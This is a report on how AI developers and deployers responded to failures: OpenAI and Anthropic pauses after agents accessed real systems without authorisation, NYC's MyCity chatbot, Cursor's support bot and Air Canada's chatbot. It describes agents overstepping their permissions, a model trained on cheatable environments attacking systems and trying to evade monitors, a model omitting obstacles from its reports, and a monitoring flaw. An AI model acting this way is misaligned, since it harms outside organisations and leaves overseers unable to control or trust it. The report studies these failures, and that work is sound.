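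OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, it scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, and in some tests it was better at evading one kind of monitoring. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models are better at noticing that they are being tested.

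GPT-6.2 was compared with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so it may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1. But OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 back partly because of how it reported its work, and GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one measure of that reporting. A shelved model can also do harm inside the company, as the long-horizon model did. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risk.

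### What Anthropic stopped, and what resumed

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests by outside partners. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case of unauthorised actions on the live internet, in its own testing. In both sets of tests the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards.

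Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compared this with OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's was more selective, since it stopped only the environments it considered riskier rather than all such training of its latest models.

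By the end of August, both kinds of cyber evaluation had resumed under new rules. Most of the reinforcement learning had too. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a monitoring program was updated. Restarting work item by item lets a company resume the safe work early without having to justify resuming the rest.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new measures are of unequal strength:

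- **Isolation.** Cyber evaluations should run with no internet access by default, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. Somebody must still seal the network, and in the incidents reported in July somebody had left it open.
- **A real-time classifier.** A classifier is a program that sorts activity into categories, in this case permitted or suspicious. Anthropic's blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The block is firm, but the classifier has to recognise the action first.
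- **Explicit limits in the prompt.** Partners should tell the model what it may and may not access. This is only an instruction.

Anthropic also requires partners to commit to these practices, but their effect depends on each partner following through. The rule about wording is useful because partners had told the models they had no internet access when the models did have it. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet", which remains correct even if the connection is open.

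A stoppage at Anthropic had the clearest restart rule of any case here. In April, before the incidents, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be repaired before it was reinstated, and it needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

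The rule relied on human reviewers, and Anthropic found that they had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training. It suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the summer's incidents, but that worse ones would have occurred without the clean-up.

The company tried to test whether faulty environments can teach a model to ignore limits by training one on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tried to get round its monitors, while the company's released models did nothing comparable. This supports the idea, but it does not measure how much the April freeze helped, since a model trained on a concentrated set of bad examples differs from one trained on a few among many good ones.

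The changes also came too late to catch the problem before release. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits had not detected misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviour, including a cybersecurity task with no permitted solution, but still says that detecting it reliably before release is difficult. According to Exame, Anthropic tightened its evaluation rules further in November and temporarily suspended some of the testing that gave models internet access.

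### People outside the company

Shutting a system down protects people from further incidents but does nothing for those already affected, some of whom may not know that anything happened. 北京商报 reports that two of the organisations Claude models had entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

OpenAI has reviewed its agents' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. OpenAI was late in notifying Australia about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Pausing the agents does not speed up these notices, and until one arrives, the operator of an affected system has no reason to search its records, replace credentials or warn its own users.

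Neither company's published restart conditions require it to finish notifying outsiders first. Such a rule would be easy to check, since the outsiders could say whether they had been notified. But it could delay a restart for a long time, because a review of old activity may keep finding new cases.

### Who can check that the condition was met

Outsiders mostly learn about these pauses from the companies that carry them out. OpenAI resumed on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems after a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified this. Anthropic said in August that it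 planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about Anthropic's latest delay. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Its purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

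Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to meet the restart condition, which outsiders can't audit. The writer accepts that the company probably did move something, because it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

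This criticism applies more to a training run than to a chatbot, because anyone could open DPD's chat or the dealership's website and see whether the bot was still there.

### What stopping costs

The main drawback of switching off a chatbot is that users lose a service. This loss was most serious at NEDA, because Tessa's users were looking for help with an illness and the charity was closing its human-staffed alternative. DPD's customers lost little because staff were still available.

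The AI developers lose mainly computing power and time. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. Unlike the pause, this extra computing continues after the restart. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. At Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

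Stricter monitoring can interrupt customers' legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might do this, particularly on long tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task ends.

Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its published safeguards, though it was pausing its riskier training environments at about the same time. These positions are compatible because halting some environments is a much smaller step than halting a model, but they show how widely the meaning of "pause" can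 vary.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also called for rules on the industry when he disclosed the delay. If every company had to stop under the same conditions, none would lose its place by stopping. Without such rules, a company has a reason to choose a condition it can meet quickly.

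Tech Trenches questions whether the cost was so high. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The writer concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. The stronger argument is that the companies mostly paused work that customers never see and kept selling their products. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception, and OpenAI took nearly two months to release a replacement.

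## Keeping the chatbot running with stronger disclaimers

A deployer can keep a faulty chatbot online and warn users not to rely on its answers. New York City did this for nearly two years with its MyCity chatbot. Because the deployer was a city government, officials had to defend the decision to reporters, the City Council and an auditor, and much of what they said is public.

### The launch and the first tests

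Then-mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 for people who wanted to start or run a business. It was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring city services together. In its announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on avoiding violations and fines. The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) managed it. The city called it a pilot in its beta phase, meaning it was still being tested.

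Five months later, reporters put ordinary questions about city law to the bot. They published the results on 29 March 2024 in The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The bot gave them, or a housing lawyer who repeated the exercise, these false answers:

- Landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city bans this, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or their family lives.
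- Landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked. In fact they cannot lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many apartments have regulated rents.
- Restaurants could refuse cash. A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it.
- Employers could take their workers' tips and change schedules without telling staff.
- Funeral homes could conceal their prices, which federal rules forbid.

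The Markup reported that the chatbot once gave one of its journalists the correct answer about vouchers, but gave the wrong one to all ten staff members who asked the same question. It made similar errors in other languages. Nobody has established whether any business acted on the advice, although the head of a restaurant trade group said an owner had alerted him to mistakes.

### The decision to keep it online

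On 2 April Adams acknowledged the answers were "wrong in some areas" and said the bot would stay up while the city fixed it. The city had already changed the notice on the bot's page, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* described, and it later changed the notice again.

| When | Warning on the page | What the page asked of users |
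|---|---|---|
| Before The Markup's report | The bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content" | Verify answers with the links the bot provides |
| Days after the report | The bot is "a beta product" and its answers may be "inaccurate or incomplete" | Always double-check; do not use answers as legal or professional advice; do not enter sensitive information |
| By January 2026 | Responses "may occasionally produce inaccurate or incomplete content" | Ask only about city government; agree to accept the bot's limitations before using it |

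The second notice was more prominent than the first and much clearer about what users should do, but the model's answers did not reflect it. When The Markup asked whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the bot said yes.

The chatbot kept giving wrong answers after the city strengthened its disclaimers. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes tests made the day after Adams spoke, in which the bot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. The bot also said that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it assessed the damage and told customers.

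### Fewer questions answered

OTI also changed the bot itself. New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of "prompt tuning" and configuration changes in April 2024. The original version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OTI moved the bot to GPT-4 Turbo in May and to GPT-4o in June.

Another change limited which questions the bot would answer. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, explained it at a City Council hearing in September 2024 (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). If someone asked about a subject outside the bot's intended use, the bot now told them so and referred them to the disclaimer. It later sent them to the main city website, NYC.gov.

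This limit did more than the notice to prevent harm, because users cannot act on wrong advice that the bot never gives. But if the limit was only a line in the prompt, the model could fail to follow it. The city's list of changes mentions prompt tuning and, from August, a way of classifying questions that the city links to a metrics dashboard, but it does not mention a separate filter that blocked questions.

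The limit also did nothing about wrong answers to questions the bot was supposed to handle, such as those a restaurant owner might ask about tips and cash payments. In City & State's *Matt Fraser still wants to expand MyCity and AI chatbot* (2025), Fraser blamed the early errors on "compounded questions that the chatbot wasn't really optimized for". That may explain some of them, but the bot also gave the wrong answer about vouchers in response to an eight-word question, "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?"

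### Claims of improvement without figures

At the September 2024 hearing, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said that people had received inaccurate answers about basic matters such as permits as recently as the week before. Fraser replied that OTI had looked up every time someone asked one of the questions in the press reports, and that there were very few outside the reported cases. This could mean that few people had asked those questions or that few had received wrong answers. The first would be little evidence of the bot's accuracy, since even a bot that is always wrong makes few errors when few people ask.

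Fraser also confirmed that OTI collected data on the accuracy of answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). In October, however, another OTI official, Alex Foard, told the Council that upgrades had reduced the errors but that he did not have "the specific quantification", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*. Foard, who was not in charge of the chatbot, also could not describe the testing before launch. He offered to take detailed questions back to the team.

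In March 2025 OTI expanded the bot from business questions to the content of 311, the city's information line. Fraser told City & State that hallucinations (answers the model makes up) had "gone down exponentially", again without giving a number. He also said the bot served thousands of people daily, but OTI's data later showed a total of just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 36 a day. Without a published error rate, the Council could not judge whether the bot was ready for a wider range of questions.

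### The Comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* on 30 December 2025. It covers the whole MyCity programme, on which the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) had spent more than $100 million. For the chatbot, the auditors examined OTI's internal reports and user ratings, then tested the bot themselves with legitimate queries, questions that the press had shown it to get wrong, inappropriate requests and questions in languages other than English.

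Only 70 people clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in July and August 2025, and 50 of them (71%) clicked "thumbs down". OTI argued that negative feedback was only about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures seem to come from the same votes, because 50 is about 2.3% of 2,200 responses. The auditors objected that OTI was counting everyone who had not voted as satisfied. They were right, but the 71% may overstate dissatisfaction, since people with a complaint may be more likely to vote.

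OTI's own review of user questions was more damaging. Of the 48 questions in the review that the bot should have answered, it had failed to answer 23, including the name of the current mayor and how to apply for childcare. By 2025 the limit meant to keep the bot within its scope was also blocking questions within that scope. People asking about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance had been told that the bot's knowledge covered only New York City government topics, although all three are such topics.

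The auditors got inconsistent answers too. They asked whether a restaurant could put out its rubbish five feet from its property line. The bot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It failed on a clumsily worded question about summer camps for a five-year-old but answered a better-worded one. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" affected the result. The auditors said this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

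Their report does not total the wrong answers in these tests, and it cautions that the results cannot be generalized to all the bot's answers. It therefore does not show whether the bot was still giving unlawful advice as often as in 2024. The report's examples are mostly refusals and inconsistencies, which would fit a bot that had become less dangerous as well as less useful.

OTI maintained that the bot was more than 95% accurate and had almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that OTI had calculated the accuracy rate from the questions it had recorded, not from all the questions users had asked. When they counted every question, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. At about 1,100 questions a month, that leaves roughly 80 to 170 without an accurate answer. The auditors' figures may be too low, because some of the unrecorded questions may have had good answers. But OTI's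 rate also left out responses it had marked as having "Room for Improvement". Its definition of a hallucination covered false or fabricated responses, so a wrongful refusal would probably not have counted.

OTI rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations. Most concerned MyCity's planning, contractors and childcare applications. One called for red-teaming, or structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. OTI said it already did this and gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. The auditors found the summary not detailed enough to show whether anyone had tested for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. OTI also disagreed with a recommendation to review whether MyCity should continue, though it welcomed a review with the incoming administration.

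OTI reported fixing some of the problems. It also pointed to the disclaimer and said it had no plans to move the bot out of beta testing.

### The closure

Zohran Mamdani became mayor two days after the audit came out. On 28 January 2026, at a press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars. He conceded that cutting it would not close the gap but cited it as an example of the previous administration's spending. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026), his spokesperson said a member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting the bot to save money. By 4 February the bot was gone. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* (2026) quotes the message that replaced it: "The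 Chatbot beta test has ended."

It is unclear whether the half a million dollars was a yearly cost. Mamdani may have meant the cost of building the bot's foundations, which was reportedly nearly $600,000. If the figure was yearly, the city paid about $38 per question at the summer 2025 rate of use.

Johnson and colleagues found that publicity contributed to the abandonment of many systems. It also contributed here, but the chatbot was abandoned only after almost two years and a change of mayor. Adams had promised to build the best chatbot system in the world, so withdrawing it would have meant admitting failure, while Mamdani could present the withdrawal as cutting his predecessor's waste.

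Closing this bot did not change how the city finds errors in its other AI tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city still had no formal process for public concerns about AI systems. A new office was due to create one, but by September the city had announced nothing about the office's work.

### The case for leaving the bot in service

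Adams argued that a deployer finds a new system's faults by letting people use it. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he told reporters. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to MapQuest, an early online map service whose directions had improved over time. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot was hostile to some users, a company vice president had similarly said that only testing with customers would reveal such failures.

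This is partly true. OTI had tested the bot in-house and with members of the public, yet it still launched with errors, and press reports prompted real changes. But the reporters found the errors by checking the law, and most users were asking the bot because they did not know the law. Users rated the answers to only about 3% of questions in summer 2025. The city could have learned much the same from a closed trial with 311 staff, who would have recognised many wrong answers before any business owner saw them.

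Officials also argued that the bot helped far more people than it misled. An OTI spokesperson said in 2024 that the bot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024) records Fraser's point that more than 70% of calls to 311 are only requests for information. If a bot took those calls, people with urgent problems would wait less. Even by the Comptroller's figures, most of the bot's answers were accurate.

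However, an average hides how much the stakes differ between answers. A correct answer about rubbish collection saves a few minutes, but a wrong one about firing a pregnant worker could lead to her losing her job and her employer being sued. The chatbot should also be compared with the service people already had. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), Fraser told the Council that nine in ten New Yorkers surveyed gave 311's agents top marks.

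The beta label was the third part of the defence. Foard told the Council that the city was open about the bot's limitations, which was true. But people usually understand a beta as a short trial, and this one lasted more than two years, during which OTI expanded it and had no plan to end it. The city also asked for more trust than the label implied, which made it hard to defend learning from public mistakes. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, alluded to the wrong refund advice from Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." He added that the city could not lose people's trust "even one time".

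Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, the housing lawyer who had tested the bot, wanted the city to take it down if it could not be accurate. Offenhartz reported that Los Angeles had taken a middle course, with chatbots that did not use large language models and drew on content the city had closely curated. Chatbots of this kind answer fewer questions but cannot invent rules.

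The defence also relied on users being able to check the answers through the links. Whether they would check depends on how a disclaimer works.

### How a disclaimer is supposed to work

A disclaimer prevents harm only if the user notices it, believes it applies to the answer in front of them, can check that answer, and does so. If a third of the remaining users dropped out at each of these four steps, only about one in five would check the answer, the share assumed earlier for the invented shop.

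The original MyCity warning was a small note on the page. Requiring visitors to agree to the bot's limitations before they could start was an improvement, because the software enforced the step and nobody could miss the screen. But the step only required a click, and people can click without reading, as they do with approval requests.

Getting users to believe the warning is harder because the rest of the page undermined it. In 2024, the page that warned of errors also described the bot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". Jevin West of the University of Washington told Offenhartz that people give government a different level of trust. A general warning also applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt any particular one. After five good answers, a user may reasonably expect the sixth to be good too.

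The city told users to check the links in the bot's answers, but The Markup found that the answers often had none. Without a link, a user had to search more than 2,000 pages for the rule, a task the bot was meant to save them. Asking the voucher question again would not have helped, since ten people got the same wrong answer.

Even users who could check the chatbot's answers might have had little reason to, because much of the MyCity advice put the loss on people outside the conversation, whom no notice to the user could have warned. If a landlord who wanted to refuse a tenant with a voucher acted on the chatbot's answer, the tenant would lose the apartment. The same is true of a waiter whose employer keeps his tips. The invented shop's customers lost their own money, so they had a motive to check.

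Some deployers also hope that a disclaimer will protect them in court, but that affects who pays for the harm, not whether it happens.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested several kinds of warning, though mostly in online studies rather than on a deployer's own website. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, groups the research by whether users are sceptical, whether they verify the answer and whether they rely on it. These are close to the steps above, and a warning that works at one step may fail at the next. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), the review concludes that warning labels may be a weak safeguard.

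*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) shows the gap between scepticism and reliance in an experiment with 2,800 people who had been in a dispute with someone they knew. Each discussed the dispute over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Above the chat, participants saw no banner, a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree), or the same warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do.

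Afterwards the researchers asked participants what they thought of the chatbot, how right they felt they were and whether they intended to repair the relationship. The labels changed how participants saw the chatbot but not its influence on them. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. Flattering someone about a quarrel is a different failure from misstating the law, but these participants were in a similar position to the landlord who got a welcome answer, and even a warning about the specific fault did not protect them.

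A warning could even increase users' confidence, for example by making the deployer look honest. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) makes a similar claim about disclaimers on financial and medical answers, but its evidence is thin. The 52 respondents, mostly young and highly educated, rated their own trust on a scale of one to five. The researchers did not measure whether anyone had read the disclaimer, and they call for a larger study. The result is a reason to test a disclaimer before relying on it, but it does not show that disclaimers usually backfire.

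Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania in which participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT on reasoning and knowledge questions. More than half used it, and they tended to accept its answers, including wrong ones.

Warnings seem to work better inside the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they relied less on its wrong answers, though some participants still relied on them. This method requires a model that expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong. The MyCity bot, by contrast, wrongly stated as fact that no regulation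 required businesses to accept cash.

A user who distrusts everything a chatbot says loses the benefit of its correct answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) describe how people may rely too much on confident but wrong advice, or too little on good advice because they mistrust its source. A useful warning would therefore reduce reliance on wrong answers only, which a notice at the top of the page cannot do because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

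*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from an invented AI. Explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on its correct answers and less on its incorrect ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained contradictions.

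This supports New York's advice to check the links, but users can follow that advice only if the bot supplies them. A deployer could ensure this by having ordinary software withhold any answer that does not link to an official page. But the software could not verify that the page supported the answer, so users would still have to open the page and check.

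## Labelling AI answers and refunding customers

An AI label identifies an answer as written by an AI system but, unlike a disclaimer, doesn't warn that it may be wrong. A company may add a label when customers complain that they mistook a bot for a member of staff, and it may also repay someone the bot misled. Cursor, which sells software to programmers, did both in 2025 after its support bot invented a company rule. Air Canada repaid a customer its chatbot had misinformed, but only after a tribunal ordered it to.

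### The invented rule at Cursor

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, began logging some users out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email signed "Sam", which described the logouts as intentional. According to the email, which eWeek quotes, Cursor limited each subscription to one device as "a core security feature".

The company had no such rule. "Sam" was a bot that had made up the rule and the reason for it. According to dev.ua, the programmer who received the email did not know this, and the answer sounded official. Once the email appeared on Reddit, other users took it as confirming a new policy. Many programmers work on several machines, and some announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions because of the rule. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* also mentions reported cancellations but gives no number.

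A Cursor representative corrected the claim on Reddit three hours later, and cofounder Michael Truell later apologised. The company refunded the customer who had complained and started labelling AI-written support emails. Some accounts mention refunds to several users, but Truell's apology referred to only one, so a single refund is better supported. The bot continued to handle support emails before staff did.

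### What the label changes

Labelling AI replies would not prevent the same failure from happening again. If ordinary software adds the label to every AI reply, the model cannot leave it off. But the bot could invent another rule, and a customer who believes it despite the label would still cancel.

Customers can tell from the label that no employee wrote the message, and perhaps that no employee read it. But the same label appears on a correct reply about an invoice and on an invented policy, so customers can't use it to judge whether an answer is right. It also doesn't show whether the bot looked anything up or whether the company will stand by the answer.

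Like a disclaimer, the label helps only customers who check the answer, and checking was unusually hard in Cursor's case. A customer who searched the website would have found no one-device rule, but they would also expect that if the rule were new. Only somebody at the company could confirm whether the rule existed.

A label also may not reach people who hear about a message secondhand. The users who cancelled after seeing the Reddit post had not received the email themselves. A label at the top of an email can easily be cropped out of a screenshot, and a user who retells the story may not mention it.

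Still, the label corrected a fault. The human first name on the email misled customers about who had answered them, and some complained about the lack of transparency, as Fortune reported. A customer who knows that a bot wrote the reply may ask for a person before cancelling, so the label is more useful than changing nothing, as long as customers can reach a person and some of them try.

An enforced boundary at Cursor would have limited what the bot could send. For example, software could have passed every email about account limits to staff, or answered it with text the company had approved. Like the code in the refund shop example, this would have worked only for emails the software recognised as being about account limits.

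### Experiments on AI labels

Researchers have tested whether a label makes people less willing to believe what an AI system writes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 government policies. The participants rated their support for the policy out of 100 before and after the conversation. The bot was the same for everyone, but the notices around it differed:

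| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| An AI label before the chat and a banner throughout | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the bot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of up to 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and their analysis ruled out anything larger. Of the participants shown the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards. The label also didn't make the bot seem colder or more manipulative.

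A likely reason is that the label gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

This limits what the experiment can show about Cursor, whose customer believed that a person had replied. An earlier experiment is closer to that situation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the stated author made no significant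 difference.

A basic label may not make people trust the source less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment with people who had been in a dispute. The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on how participants rated the chatbot, and only the banners that warned of flattery slightly lowered their trust in it.

News readers seem to react more strongly. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, reviews earlier research in which people found news less trustworthy when it carried an AI label. In one study it covers, labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. Another found no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the content was. If a label on a support desk's answers lowered trust in true and false statements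 alike, customers would doubt the correct answers too.

None of these experiments tested a company's statement about its own rules. People reading an argument about college sport can weigh the reasons, but customers accept a support email largely because they think the writer knows the policy. A label might therefore matter more in customer support. A company could easily test this by sending volunteers the same wrong answer with and without a label, then comparing how many asked to speak to a person.

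The third notice in the British experiment suggests what a better label might contain. It told participants which position the bot would argue for, how it would do so and that it had instructions to hide its aim. This cut the bot's influence roughly in half, but it also made participants view the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. For a support bot, the equivalent might be "Nobody has checked this reply against our policies." Unlike the plain label in the experiment, this would probably tell people something they did not know. But nobody has shown that the effect would carry over to support bots, and few companies would want to put that sentence on every email.

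### The EU's duty to disclose an AI system

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has generally required providers to design systems that interact with people, including support bots, so that users know they are dealing with AI.

The EU amended the Act shortly before that date, which caused some doubt about which rules would start on time. Net Influencer reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the chatbot rule. EY notes that providers of generative systems already on the market also received an extension, until 2 December 2026, to meet the requirements for labelling generated content. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the transparency duties otherwise applied immediately, regardless of when a system was launched.

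The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe what counts as telling people that they are dealing with AI. They do not bind the courts, but they cover Cursor's situation closely. They list customer support among the uses that need a notice, and accept an AI label at the top of an agent's email. Providers cannot rely on a line in the terms and conditions, a general statement that a website uses AI, or vague words such as "assistant". The exception for cases where it is obvious that customers are talking to a machine is narrow, and the guidelines give helpdesk chatbots as an example of what it excludes.

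An unlabelled support email that an AI system signs "Sam" would probably breach these rules today. The duty falls on the provider, so a shop that rents a finished chatbot can normally expect the vendor to build in the notice, but a company that launches its own bot must add it itself.

The guidelines also let a company omit the label if staff properly review an AI draft and send it themselves, because the customer is then dealing with a person. This could help the customer more than a label, since the reviewer may stop an invented rule before it goes out. Just giving staff the option to step in doesn't remove the need for a label.

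The Commission says the notice should help people decide how far to trust AI and avoid relying on it too much. The experiments give little reason to expect a bare label to do that, though it does at least stop companies from passing off a bot as an employee. The guidelines add that companies giving the notice must still follow EU consumer law, which already prohibits misleading statements about a product or service. A company can therefore label its chatbot correctly and still be responsible for what the chatbot tells a customer.

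### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot said that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

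The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid full price for flights both ways. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had said whether Moffatt could apply for it later.

Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and kept asking for the refund over the winter. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link and refused the refund. At some point Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

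The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. It rejected Air Canada's two main defences.

The correct information was one click away on Air Canada's website, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate.

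Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts often attribute those words to the airline, but they are his summary of its position. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

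Air Canada also mentioned the terms of its tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions, but did not provide the relevant part. Rivers therefore didn't decide whether a written term could have protected the airline.

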